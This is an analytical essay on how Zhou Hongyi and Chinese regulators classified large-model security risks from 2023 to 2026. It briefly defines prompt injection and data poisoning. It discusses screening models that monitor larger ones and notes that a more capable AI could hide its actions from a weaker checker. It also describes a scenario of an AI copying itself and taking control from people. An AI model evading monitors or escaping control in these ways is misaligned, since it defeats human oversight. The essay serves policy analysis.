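# Zhou Hongyi's classification of large-model security risks, 2023 to 2026

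## Zhou Hongyi and the first warnings, February to July 2023

Zhou Hongyi (周鸿祎), the founder of the Chinese internet security company 360, has spoken publicly about the dangers of artificial intelligence since early 2023. In talks, interviews and policy proposals, he sorts the security risks of large models into classes. ("Large model" is the usual Chinese term for a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT, or for a similar general-purpose AI model.) The number and order of the classes vary, but four subjects recur: technical and network attacks, data and content, faults in the algorithm itself, and the possibility that AI more capable than people endangers humanity. Zhou was warning about the last of these months before he classified any risks, and within weeks of his first warning he was also saying that it was too early to worry.

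Zhou was born in Huanggang, Hubei province, in 1970 and made his name with 3721, a search service that sold Chinese keywords for use in place of web addresses in Roman letters. Yahoo bought it in 2004 and put him in charge of its Chinese business. He fell out with Yahoo's management and in 2005 started Qihoo 360 with Qi Xiangdong. The company makes antivirus software, a browser and a search engine. Zhou also sits on the national committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), an advisory body to which he submits proposals each March. In 2023 he asked for closer work between technology companies and scientific institutions and for open-source large-model projects, according to Jiemian's *360 Technology boss calls for better commercial-institutional cooperation in tech*. In November 2024 he became chair of the first AI committee of the World Internet Conference,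 a Beijing-based organisation, and was the only entrepreneur to hold such a post, as 任 and 杨 (2024) reported in *360集团创始人周鸿祎：把握六大应用场景 走专业大模型之路*.

Zhou sells both AI and protection from it. On 29 March 2023 he showed an audience a prototype chatbot. Yicai Global's *Chinese Cybersecurity Giant 360 Jumps After Founder Showcases Its Self-Developed ChatGPT-Like Bot* (2023) reports that 360's shares briefly rose by the daily limit of 10 percent the next day, at a time when the company was expecting to report a large loss for 2022. By June, 360 had a fuller product and was building it into its browser, search engine and security software. A warning about AI could therefore help Zhou's security business, but a general slowdown in AI would hurt his AI business.

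### Anquan and other terms

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Engineers who write in English often distinguish the two, using "safety" for accidents and other unintended harm and "security" for protection against attackers. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on Chinese technical vocabulary, lists AI safety, AI security, functional safety and cybersecurity among the terms that Chinese scholars build on this root, and proposes a separate word, *anbao* (安保), for security. The paper's opening example is the British government's AI Safety Institute, which later replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, a change that would not appear in the usual Chinese translation.

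Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security" for the same Chinese word. A Chinese draft standard for AI services came with its own English title, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, but translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote "safety" in most places. English reports on Zhou usually use "security", which fits his role as head of a security company but can make his meaning look narrower than it is. In February 2023 he said that security, in ChatGPT's case, was less a matter of technical detail than of social and ethical consequences.

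Some other terms recur in his talks. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. For example, 360's own prototype put Lionel Messi's goals for Argentina at 100 when the right figure was 102. Content security concerns whether a model's output is true, lawful and harmless, which in China includes being politically acceptable. A chatbot fails this test if it recommends a dangerous dose of medicine or repeats a banned account of a political event. Data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data so that its answers go wrong, as when a seller floods the web with fake reviews and a model trained on them recommends the product. Prompt injection means feeding a model text that makes it disregard its developer's instructions. An attacker might hide such text in a web page that a user asks the model to summarise.

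An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. For example, it can buy a train ticket instead of just listing the departures. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. A small case would be an agent that continues a job after its operator has ordered it to stop. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which could do bookkeeping one week and physics the next. Zhou has used this last idea more loosely. In July 2023 he spoke of large models as already enabling a form of general AI, as Gao (2023) reported in *Founder of Chinese internet security company 360 sees real opportunity*.

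### Two forecasts of a conscious machine

On 23 February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Chinese news site The Paper reported Zhou's view that the chatbot was likely to become self-aware within two to three years, and that this would threaten the human race. *ChatGPT Could Threaten Mankind in Two or Three Years* (Shi, 2023) summarised his remarks in English. Zhou said that earlier programs matched keywords to existing answers and understood nothing, whereas ChatGPT answered flexibly and more like a person. He argued that with hundreds of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), it would acquire abilities that its designers could not predict.

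That is a reason to expect surprises, but Shi's summary gives no argument for the much larger steps to self-awareness and then to a threat to humanity. Zhou was more concrete about crime. Hackers had already shown that ChatGPT could write phishing e-mails, which trick people into giving away passwords, and 360 was working on ways to detect AI-generated attacks automatically.

In the same remarks, Zhou said he thought Chinese companies were less far behind Microsoft and Google than people imagined. He hoped China would have world-leading chatbots in two to three years, and argued that the work therefore deserved full support. On this timetable, China would catch up at about the time he expected the most advanced systems to become a danger to everyone.

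Zhou repeated the warning to a more official audience on 25 March, at the China Development Forum, hosted by a research centre of the State Council, China's cabinet. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier that month. According to China Banking News (2023), Zhou now expected some version between GPT-6 and GPT-8 to develop consciousness and become a new form of life. He also said, as he had not in February, that models might come to update and upgrade themselves, perhaps at an exponential rate, and that people would then face "unpredictable security challenges". This is a more serious concern than consciousness alone, because a system that improves itself faster than people can check it could be dangerous whether or not it is conscious. But the forecast had become harder to test, because Zhou had replaced a period of years with version numbers, which OpenAI assigns as it chooses.

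China Banking News called the predictions "outlandish", but they were a small part of a mostly enthusiastic speech. Zhou described GPT as a new industrial revolution, bigger than the internet or the iPhone. He compared large models to power plants and data to coal, and predicted that every company and individual would have a customised model. He expected no serious unemployment in the short term and saw no insurmountable technical barrier to catching up with GPT-4, which he thought would take China two to three years.

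Zhou at first treated consciousness as the condition for AI becoming dangerous, but by October 2026 he claimed, in 钛媒体's *周鸿祎谈AI：尽头不是能源，是安全*, that AI could turn against people without it.

### The reply to the pause letter

At the end of March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with technological risks to humanity, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The organisers wanted the time used to create new governance institutions, safety standards and ways of auditing models. Signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

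Zhou answered the letter on 30 March, the day after showing off his prototype, in a post on the Chinese social network Weibo. He wrote that failing to develop the technology was the greatest security risk. Large models would raise productivity and make countries more competitive, so China had to catch up. He put Chinese companies about two years behind GPT-4 and said it was too early to worry about the risks. Liu (2023), in *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks*, presented this as a dismissal of the letter's concerns. China Daily (2023) explicitly linked his last two points, reporting that the worry was premature because China was behind. In the fullest English account, Global Times' *AI development ‘should not stop’, as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023), Zhou also argued that the evolution of AI no longer depended on any individual's will, and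 that people working with machines would become "Homo sapiens 2.0".

Other Chinese executives said much the same that day at the Boao Forum, an annual conference of politicians and business leaders. Du Lan of the speech-technology company iFlytek said a technology could not be stopped or reversed once it had advanced, and Shen Dou of Baidu wanted Chinese companies to act quickly instead of thinking too much. But at least one prominent Chinese figure, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had signed the letter. Zeng told 沈 (2023), a reporter for the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao, that generative models could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks, and that companies were racing to build them but few explained how they would guard against the risks. He doubted that six months would be enough.

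In the same Weibo post that advised against worrying yet, Zhou again predicted, as he had at the China Development Forum, that GPT-6 to GPT-8 would develop consciousness and might even evolve into a new species. He added that nobody had a definitive answer to the security challenges this would bring. Jiang quoted this part of the post in *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause in AI*, but the Global Times and China Daily accounts omitted it.

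### Do the positions fit together?

Warning of a conscious machine is consistent with opposing a pause if a pause would not remove the danger. Suppose that someone will build GPT-6 whatever China does. If China stopped, it would face the same conscious machine as everyone else, but with a weaker economy and no comparable technology of its own. On this reading, "too early to worry" would apply to Chinese models, which were nowhere near the level at which Zhou expected trouble.

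The English versions of the post use "security" both for the challenges that AI will bring and for what a lack of development puts at risk. The Chinese word is almost certainly *anquan* both times, but the first use means protection from a machine and the second means something close to national strength. Zhou could therefore hold, without contradicting himself, that AI was a grave threat to *anquan* and that going without it was a graver one.

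I do not think this reading rescues the reply as an argument against the letter, however.

The signatories asked for a halt only to systems more powerful than GPT-4. Zhou estimated that no Chinese company would have one for two years, so a six-month pause would not have hindered Chinese development, as he himself wrote, and would have let China close about a quarter of the gap. He argued against "not developing", but the signatories had not asked Chinese companies at their level to stop. The American computer scientist Andrew Ng made a better objection. He called the moratorium unrealistic unless governments stepped in, and thought government intervention would be bad policy.

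The dates also weaken Zhou's case for waiting. In February 2023 he expected ChatGPT to become a threat in two to three years, which meant between early 2025 and early 2026. Two years from the Weibo post is the spring of 2025. If China put off worrying until it had caught up with GPT-4, it would start at about the time Zhou had expected the threat, with no time left to prepare. Being behind would also not protect anyone in China from a dangerous American model, because a threat to humanity is not confined to the country that builds it. On this point, Zeng's case for preparing early is much stronger than Zhou's for waiting.

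When Zhou launched 360's model on 13 June, he said that he wanted to take back his claim that ChatGPT was two years ahead, as Li reported in *360 releases Smart Brain*. *China's Latest ChatGPT Rival Is 360 Zhinao 4.0* (Lv, 2023) quotes him as saying that Chinese models were now level with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and were chasing GPT-4 "at a rate beyond imagination". Eleven weeks earlier, he had given the two-year gap as the reason not to worry. Neither article reports him saying that it was now time to worry, or how capable a model would have to be before it was.

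Commercial interest is a simpler explanation and may well have played a part, since a pause would have been awkward for Zhou, who had shown a prototype the day before. But the timing is the only evidence for it, and it does not explain why he kept repeating a forecast that made his own type of product sound frightening.

### Co-pilots and cages

By the summer, Zhou was giving advice that companies could use. China had at least 79 large language models by the end of May, and he wanted many more. In a speech in Tianjin on 18 May, summarised in China Daily's *Quotes from tech biz leaders at 7th WIC*, he said he expected every city and government department to have its own. The practical question was what could go wrong when an office or factory started using one.

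At the Nishan Dialogue, a World Internet Conference event in Qufu, Shandong province, in late June, Zhou listed four weaknesses of public models, meaning those open to anyone. Ma (2023), in *Building secure, trusted AI*, gives them as a lack of industry-specific knowledge, risks to data security, untrustworthy content, and cost. According to Gao, Zhou explained the same list in more detail in Beijing on 2 July. He said that a public model knows little about a company's internal operations, so its answers lack professional depth, and that a company that supplies its know-how to train such a model may see it leak. He added that nobody can guarantee that the content is trustworthy, and that a model with hundreds of billions of parameters is expensive to train and run.

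Only the second and third items are security risks in the ordinary sense. The others are reasons a customer might be disappointed, so the list is more a buyer's guide than a classification of dangers. Zhou's remedy for every item was smaller, specialised models trained on an organisation's own knowledge and run on systems it controls. This keeps confidential data in-house and lowers the cost, but it does less for trustworthiness because a small private model can also hallucinate. Zhou's three-stage classification came later that year.

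He had two rules for handling the unreliability that remained, and one was to treat the model as a "co-pilot". The news agency 經濟通 reported that at Nishan he called this the key to keeping large models secure and controllable, with the model assisting and human will playing the decisive part throughout the decision loop. For instance, a model might draft a reply to a customer's complaint, and an employee would decide whether to send it.

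The other rule, from the Beijing speech, was to keep models "in a cage", separate from an organisation's existing business systems. Zhou's reason, quoted by Shen in *Chinese tech entrepreneur says large language models should be ‘kept in a cage’*, was that a model built closely into a company's operations from the start, and used for complicated applications, "could be hard to restrain". In the complaint example, the model would have no connection to the accounts database, so a wrong answer could not cause a wrong payment. Unlike the co-pilot rule alone, the cage limits the damage even when the employee is careless.

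Zhou's stated reason for both rules was that the models of 2023 were "unreliable", and the rules make sense for any tool that is often right and sometimes badly wrong. Neither depends on models being conscious or on any forecast. They do limit what a model can be used for, because without access to the business systems it cannot do much of the work that was supposed to bring about an industrial revolution. Zhou meant the cage for the early period of adoption. At the same conference he looked forward to large models becoming as common as databases, on phones, in cars and inside governments. Neither Shen nor Gao reports what conditions a model would have to meet before it could be let out of the cage.

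## The classification takes shape, August to November 2023

By November 2023 Zhou had a general scheme that divided the risks of large models into three classes, the last of which concerned the survival of humanity. He gave two versions of it, four weeks apart, that differ in which risks belong to each class. A speech in August already contained some of the material, but not the classes.

### August: content and control

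At the eleventh Internet Security Conference (ISC), which opened on 9 August, Zhou said that AI was causing more security problems, and more complicated ones, than people had expected. According to Global Times, he singled out content security and human control of models as problems that generative AI would make more prominent. He treated network attacks as an older problem, saying that governments and companies had bought plenty of security equipment but still could not see many attacks by foreign states.

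His example of a content problem was hallucination. He said it does no harm in entertainment and might give a novelist or scriptwriter an idea, but the result could be catastrophic if a model used for diagnosis invents a cancer on a patient's MRI scan. On control, he pointed out that users can talk a model into giving answers its developer meant it to refuse.

Zhou had already discussed hallucination on 31 May, when he called it the biggest shortcoming of large models and also one of their characteristics. Huanqiu's *360周鸿祎:AI的发展是必然趋势,要充分掌握大模型的核心技术* reports his explanation that a search engine copies a piece of knowledge, whereas a model tries to digest it and loses some of the detail. He therefore thought models were not yet fit for law, education or medicine.

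In the August speech, Zhou gave no timescale and did not mention a danger to humanity. The newspaper's editor, not Zhou, wrote the introduction's warning that out-of-control AI could bring devastating disaster.

### October and November: three classes

Zhou presented the first three-part version at a national academic exchange on computer security, which Sina Technology reported on 13 October. Short-term risks, which he considered the most urgent, came mainly from the model itself and covered network security, data security and the security of generated content. Medium-term risks came from people who used models maliciously, for example by swapping a face in a video or imitating a voice to commit fraud. The long-term risk was that more powerful AI would threaten human survival.

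He gave the other version in an interview at the World Internet Conference's summit in Wuzhen, Zhejiang province, which opened on 8 November. Liu and Li (2023) report in *数据投喂泄露隐私,算法生成虚假信息,大模型时代怎么防范安全风险?* that each class now had one name for its level and another for its time frame: elementary or near-term, intermediate or mid-term, and advanced or long-term.

| | October 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
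| Short or near term | Problems of the model itself: network security, data security, generated content | Technical attacks: on networks, on software flaws and on data, including poisoned training data |
| Medium term | Malicious use by people, such as face- and voice-swapping fraud | Content security, including help to criminals with attack code and fraud e-mails |
| Long term | More powerful AI threatens human survival | Models surpass people and may not be content to remain tools |
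| Zhou's comment | Short-term risks are the most urgent | Near-term problems are relatively easy to solve, mid-term ones harder |

The main change is that generated content moved from the short-term class to the medium-term one. Four cases show how much difference this makes.

In October Zhou classed poisoned training data as a data security problem, which made it a short-term risk. It remained one in November, when he named it as a leading example of a near-term technical attack.

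A fabricated diagnosis changed category between October and November. In October it was a fault in generated content, which put it among the most urgent problems. In November it could only go under content security, the middle category. By then Zhou was talking mostly about people with bad intentions, so a model that invents a tumour for a well-meaning doctor fitted badly there, even though he had used a fabricated diagnosis in August to explain content security.

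A fraud e-mail written with a model is a medium-term risk in both versions, in October because a person was misusing the model and in November because the model had produced harmful content.

In both reports, the long-term risk is a model more capable than people. Neither report mentions consciousness, which was central to Zhou's forecasts in February and March. In November he asked whether a model that surpassed people would still be content to serve as their tool, and a model could stop serving people without being aware of anything.

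The November classes also overlap. If someone poisons a model's training data and the model then reports a tumour that isn't there, the cause is a technical attack and the result is a content problem. One of these classes is supposed to be relatively easy to solve and the other harder, but a hospital with a false diagnosis would not know which it was dealing with until it found the cause.

### Time, difficulty and cause

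Zhou labelled his classes of risk by time, but only the long-term class contained something that had not happened yet. He put face-swapping fraud in the medium term while describing it as increasingly rampant. Hackers had used ChatGPT to write phishing e-mails by February, as he had said himself, and models had been inventing facts for as long as the public had used them.

The time labels make more sense as an estimate of how long each problem will take to solve. This fits the November version, in which Zhou called the near-term problems easier and the mid-term ones harder. On this reading, though, "long-term" doesn't indicate when the danger will arrive. If Zhou still held to his February forecast of two to three years, the hardest problem on his list was also among the more pressing. But he described it as something that had not happened yet and was no reason to hold back development.

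The October version divides risks most clearly by cause, with short-term risks coming from the model itself and medium-term risks from what people do with it. In *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) find existing classifications of language-model risk fragmented and propose a similar division between risks that arise inside a model and those that arise from its application. Zhou returned to a similar division in an interview with China Daily (2024), where he named the inherent risks of large models and their misuse by criminals as two challenges that AI poses for cybersecurity.

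The October version is better for helping a company decide whether to look for trouble in its model or in the people using it. The November version is useful for separating problems that security engineers already know how to handle from those they do not, but it puts a model's mistakes and a criminal's fraud e-mails under one heading. The long-term class fits neither scheme very well, because Zhou defined it by how capable the model is. A model that surpassed people could become dangerous through its own faults, the orders of a malicious owner, or both.

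### Where the four-part form comes from

The usual summary of Zhou's views has four headings: technical and network attacks, data and content, faults of the algorithm, and danger to humanity. No known dated statement by Zhou lists all four. The four-part form is best understood as a summary of overlapping versions, not as a list he announced on a particular date.

Three of the headings are easy to find in the autumn of 2023. In both October and November, network attacks are in the first class and the danger to humanity is last. Data and content are together in October, but in November data stays with the technical attacks and content moves to the middle.

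Zhou never gave faults of the algorithm their own class. In August they appeared under content security, as hallucination. In October they were presumably part of "generated content", among the problems of the model itself. By November they had almost disappeared. Zhou mentioned "algorithm attacks" on a model's safeguards, but hallucination happens without an attacker. The omission matters because he had called hallucination the biggest shortcoming of large models less than six months earlier. The World Internet Conference's *发展负责任的生成式人工智能* (2023), a report issued at Wuzhen that same week with three 360 employees among its drafters, put hallucination under a separate heading for algorithms.

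Wu Jiangxing of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who also spoke at the August conference, had come closer to describing such a class. He said that nobody can explain the results of deep learning because the neural network is a black box, and that the method depends too heavily on its training samples. He called these problems "endogenous", meaning that they arise within the system, and added that they mix with ordinary software flaws and back doors, which makes them harder to deal with. A defender may then be unable to tell whether a wrong output comes from the network's normal operation or from an intruder.

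Later lists did not consistently use the four headings either. In a March 2024 interview, reprinted in 360's *《中国日报》等刊发全国政协委员周鸿祎两会采访*, Zhou spoke of dangers in technology, content and ethics. A four-part list accompanied a November 2025 talk at Wuzhen by Hu Zhenquan, president of the company's 360 Digital Security Group. Huanqiu's *乌镇峰会|360胡振泉发布《大模型安全白皮书》,构筑全链路AI安全防护网* (2025) gives the parts as traditional, content, application and future security, with application in place of the algorithm.

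### Four principles and a small model

Zhou attached remedies to the classes of risk from the start. In October he organised the remedies under four principles: a large model should be secure, benevolent, credible and controllable. An earlier version dates from June, when 經濟通 reported him asking for models that were secure and credible, controllable and easy to use. By October, "benevolent" had replaced "easy to use". In practice, "benevolent" meant that the model should not do harm, and 360 proposed to ensure this with another model.

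In August, Zhou had described placing a small AI model between the user and the large one. The small model checks whether each request has a harmful purpose, and it can also sort and check the large model's output before the user sees it. It does not have to be very capable. It also does not need information on how to commit the crimes it screens for, so someone who deceives it cannot get dangerous knowledge out of it. Zhou later called the general approach "using models to control models".

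The small model's job varied from month to month. In August it screened both questions and answers, in October it was to train and monitor the large model, and in November it filtered questions before the large model replied. Zhou's August claim that it would solve content security to a certain extent was about right.

360's filter works best on plainly malicious requests. Fraud e-mails are harder to catch, because either a bank or a thief could request a polite message asking a customer to confirm account details. A filter on questions cannot catch a fabricated diagnosis, because the doctor's question is innocent. Checking the answers would help only if the small model knew enough medicine to notice the mistake, and Zhou's main point was that it did not need to know much. The filter also cannot stop a criminal who runs his own face-swapping program, because he will not install it.

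The filter is also a model, so it is open to some of the same attacks as the model it protects. In November Zhou said that built-in safeguards were easy to attack, but he did not say why a separate small model would be harder to attack. One argument is that an attacker would have to get the same words past both models.

360 had a different tool for credibility, its search engine. Zhou had explained in May that a search could verify and correct a model's answer where accuracy mattered. In the MRI example, the system might look up whether the feature it has described is a sign of cancer. This would catch a false medical claim but not a false description of the image, because search results would not show what is on that patient's scan.

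To make models controllable, Zhou announced a software framework for agents that would both make a model more powerful and constrain it. It can do both if it decides which tools the model may use. A travel-booking agent built this way could search for trains and reserve a seat, but would need an employee's approval to pay. The framework is a step away from the "cage" of July, when Zhou had wanted models kept separate from a company's existing business systems. Whether it constrains a model depends entirely on the permissions the company grants, and if the company grants all of them, the model becomes more powerful but is not constrained.

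In October he also corrected one part of his July advice, saying that the specialised models he had recommended inherit the security problems of the general model they are built on. A hospital that trains a general model on its own records would therefore still have to guard against invented diagnoses.

None of these remedies was meant for a model that surpasses people. Asked about that at Wuzhen, Zhou said that technology would keep evolving and would ultimately have to solve the challenges it brings. He gave no reason to expect the solution to arrive before the problem. His answer also seems at odds with his remark in the same interview that stopping a model from doing evil, a matter of content security, had already gone beyond the bounds of technology. If content security is more than a technical problem, it is hard to see why technology alone should solve the larger problem of a model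 that surpasses people. The small model is little help here either. It can be weaker than the system it watches because it only has to recognise a bad request, but in the long-term class the danger comes from the system itself, which might be able to hide what it was doing from a weaker checker.

### The seller's interest

360 was selling most of this. Zhou described the classes in October while presenting the company's own security system for models, which he said was also available to partners and customers as a product whose name translates roughly as "large-model security steward". It included network and data protection, a content guardrail, improved knowledge through search, and data monitoring. These functions match the short-term class almost exactly. At Wuzhen he also called for public platforms for security services and more products to protect data and personal information, according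 to Tsinghua University's *Industry experts call for AI governance, cooperation* (2023).

360's product catalogue probably influenced Zhou's classification. He called the short-term risks the most urgent, and those were the risks 360 had the most to offer against. He also said that the biggest obstacle to wider use of large models was making them truly secure and usable, a view that suited 360's interests as a security company. A customer might reasonably have put cost first, and Zhou himself had listed it among the weaknesses of public models in the summer.

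But the interest does not make the risks imaginary, and people with no such product to sell named several of them independently. At the August conference Luo Fengying, an official of China's internet regulator, raised the accuracy and truthfulness of generated information. At Wuzhen the legal scholar Ji Weidong warned that large models could compromise privacy more than search engines do. Two competitors also had similar products there. The security company Qi An Xin was showing a "large-model guard", and Alibaba had a security package. These products show that there was a market, but they are weaker evidence of the risks than Luo's and Ji's statements, because companies can all exaggerate the same danger.

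The long-term class is the hardest to explain as salesmanship, because 360 had nothing to sell against it. Fear of long-term risks may have made customers more willing to pay for protection from more immediate ones, but Zhou did little to encourage that fear, since he played the long-term risks down.

The objection applies most strongly to the remedies. Zhou gave no figures for how many harmful requests the small screening model stopped or how many harmless ones it blocked by mistake, so a buyer who accepted every risk on his list would still have no evidence that the product would reduce them. In August he did give figures for a different model, which distinguishes real network attacks from false alarms. He said it was right more than 96 to 97 percent of the time, compared with a little over 80 percent for a good human analyst, and that 360 would start using it once it passed 99 percent.

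## Official Chinese classifications and Zhou's policy proposals, 2023 to 2025

While Zhou was revising his classes in 2023, Chinese officials were writing rules and principles for the same technology, and some of their wording is close to his. Officials called for standards and testing before Zhou did, but Zhou separated a model's own faults from malicious misuse before the main official framework did. Some of the common vocabulary is older than ChatGPT. These dates do not suggest that one side was simply echoing the other.

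### Three documents from 2023

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* on 13 July 2023. The Measures are binding and set out duties for companies rather than classes of risk. The first item requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bars them from producing material that incites subversion, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. It also covers terrorism, pornography, and false and harmful information. Separate items cover discrimination, intellectual property and unfair competition, and the lawful rights of other people, but none covers loss of control.

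The rules apply only to services for the public in mainland China. *平衡与发展*, a commentary for the law firm Han Kun (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023), points out that regulators explicitly excluded research and internal company use after consulting on a stricter draft in April. The exclusion covered much of what Zhou was recommending that summer, such as a specialised model that a factory trains on its own records for its own staff.

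The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in English on 20 October, is a set of principles addressed to other countries. The ministry does not classify risks in it, but objects to the manipulation of public opinion, terrorist misuse, biased data and the theft of personal information. It addresses control in only part of a sentence, in a paragraph about testing, where it asks developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" but does not describe how control might fail.

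The World Internet Conference's *Developing Responsible Generative Artificial Intelligence Research Report and Consensus* (2023), the Wuzhen report that three 360 employees helped draft, is closer to a classification. According to Liu and Li, its risk chapter covers data (bias, privacy leaks and contamination) and algorithms (hallucination and attacks on the model). It adds two "deeper" risks: an ethical breakdown as AI changes relations between people and machines, and a wider development gap between societies. The closest risk to loss of control in their account is that people may come to depend on AI to think for them. This could happen with a fairly modest model, whereas Zhou was asking at the same summit about a model that surpassed people.

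### The AI Safety Governance Framework

On 9 September 2024, TC260, a committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, the first full official classification of AI risks. The framework is non-binding guidance.

TC260 divided the risks into two classes with 13 entries each. Inherent risks come from models and algorithms, data, or the wider AI system, including its chips and software. Application risks fall into four groups: cyberspace, the real world, cognition and ethics. The cognitive group covers propaganda and "information cocoons", in which personalised services narrow what people see.

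TC260 lists loss of control as the last entry under ethics, the last group of application risks. It describes a future AI that acquires resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to take control from people. This entry would fit at least as well among the inherent risks, because nobody is applying a system that copies itself against its owner's wishes.

TC260's remedy for this entry is also limited, consisting only of emergency management and control measures for AI in government, critical infrastructure and public safety. These measures might let a power company shut down a faulty system, but they would do little about a copy running on someone else's computers.

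TC260 also uses "loss of control" in a more ordinary sense, for systems such as self-driving cars that go wrong through misuse or attack. This loose usage may reflect the lack of an established definition. Tsinghua University's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025) found none for AI in Chinese literature, and distinguished a system that fails to follow rules or human wishes from people who can no longer manage it. A car with a faulty braking system fits the first description even if its driver can still switch it off.

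Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European standards project in China, describes a third class, derivative risks, for AI's effects on society and the environment, including lost jobs, energy demand and harm to education. The new version also has five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on what a system is for, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it.

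Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists self-aware AI beyond human control among the derivative risks, although it wrongly attributes the same three classes to version 1.0. The more important change may be in an appendix on trustworthy AI. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the appendix lists loss of control first among its principles and requires that people keep the final decision. The drafters suggest circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These are more specific than the emergency measures of 2024, but they still depend on the system being unable to stop anyone from using the switch.

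In January 2026 TC260's secretariat circulated a draft practice guide to the security of AI applications, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则*. It is separate from the Framework, not a new version of it.

### Standards and evaluations, March 2024

Zhou took his own proposals to the CPPCC's annual session in March 2024. China Daily's *CPPCC member urges focus on AI security* (2024) reports that he wanted China to draft security standards for large models and evaluate them to prevent misuse and exploitation. He grouped the dangers under technology, content and ethics. He cited deepfakes, which criminals could use for fraud and which could also be a weapon against a country's political and national security systems.

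Officials had already started on both parts of the proposal. The Initiative of October 2023 called for testing and assessment based on levels of risk. TC260 had also issued a technical document, *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024), on 29 February, five days before the China Daily article, after a preliminary draft the previous October. CSET counts more than 30 specific risks in the document, including copyright infringement and the disclosure of personal information, and notes that it specifies how companies' models should handle questions about China's political system and history. Zhou may have wanted something broader, such as standards for models inside companies, but the article does not identify a gap he wanted to fill.

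Zhou's reasons were partly about competition with the United States. He thought China could close the gap with GPT-4 in one to two years, and said leadership in AI mattered to the country's fate. In another interview that month, which 360 reprinted, he urged early attention to large-model security so that China would not face restrictions in future international competition. A year earlier, he had cited the need to keep up as a reason not to worry about security yet.

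None of these reports explains what Zhou meant by "ethics". Six months later TC260 put loss of control under that heading, but this does not show that Zhou meant the same thing.

### Inherent risks and misuse, summer 2024

Zhou's description of the risks most closely matched the Framework's that summer. *360 Group invest in cybersecurity large models* (Ma, 2024) reports that he named two challenges in an interview on 31 July: the inherent security risks of large language models, and malicious actors who use AI to make attack software and phishing websites. TC260 published its division into inherent and application risks 40 days later.

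The two divisions differ more than their labels suggest. TC260's application risks include criminal misuse, but also risks that do not require a criminal, such as an employee pasting confidential documents into a chatbot, or changes in employment that unsettle society. Zhou's second challenge covers only a small part of these application risks.

TC260 also probably did not take the idea from the interview. Forty days is a short time to write a framework with 26 risks and matching countermeasures, and Zhou had used a similar division in October 2023. The distinction was also not unusual. A Tsinghua University draft report, *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, mentions a division between risks of an AI system itself and risks that the system enables. People who work in security routinely ask whether a product is faulty and whether someone is abusing it, so they could arrive at this division independently.

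In a 2026 paper in the journal *中国工程科学*, Jia and colleagues tried to give such a division a firmer basis. They attribute the fragmentation of existing schemes to two separate lines of research. One traces technical causes through data, algorithms and models, while the other starts from harm to fairness, particular groups or culture. Researchers in the first line might classify a biased hiring model as a data problem, while those in the second might classify it as discrimination.

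The team collected 523 cases dating from January 2021 to December 2024. Six language models filled in a standard card for each case, and human experts reviewed the cases on which the models disagreed. This produced 28 types of risk in nine categories. In 255 cases the model went wrong without malicious interference, and in 268 an outsider acted deliberately. These counts do not show how common each kind is in practice, because the cases came from research papers, technical reports and incident databases, which do not record everything that goes wrong.

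The four cases from Zhou's 2023 versions show how much the three schemes differ. Some of the placements are inferences from the definitions.

| Case | Zhou, July 2024 | TC260, version 1.0 | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Unclear | Inherent, under data | Application, as an attack on training |
| Fabricated diagnosis | Inherent | Inherent, as unreliable output, and again under real-world application risks | Inherent, as hallucination |
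| Fraud e-mail written with a model | Malicious misuse | Application, under cyberspace | Application, probably as abuse of a service |
| AI beyond human control | No clear place | Application, under ethics | Left to a separate assessment |

The two schemes put poisoned data in different categories because TC260 classifies risks by where the fault is, while Jia and colleagues classify them by whether someone caused them on purpose. A company using both schemes would have to count the same incident twice or choose between them. Jia and colleagues leave catastrophic risk out of their three grades (high, medium and low) because it combines very low probability with extreme harm and deep uncertainty, and they think it needs specialists who know the particular setting. That is reasonable for a scheme built on past cases, but it means the scheme can't help readers decide how seriously to take Zhou's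 last class.

Qi Jiayin and Fang Binxing, who co-wrote the paper, used a different scheme in *生成式人工智能系统的安全风险评估框架构建研究*, which they worked on with Li Zewei. It assesses generative AI on three dimensions: the faithfulness of the algorithm, the technology's hold on its users and infrastructure, and the government's capacity to manage it.

### Tolerance for hallucination, March 2025

China Daily's *Two sessions* (2025) reports that at the March 2025 CPPCC session, Zhou asked regulators to tolerate hallucination in moderation and let companies correct "general mistakes" themselves. He thought this would encourage bolder competition and help more companies repeat the success of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek.

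As in 2023, Zhou treated hallucination as part of how models work. In Global Times' *‘Using AI to secure AI’ in large language model applications* (2025), he called it "an inherent trait" and argued that a model without it would not be intelligent. The ability to make unexpected connections, which underlies hallucination, could also help a model propose new drug molecules. The main change from 2023 was in what he asked of the government.

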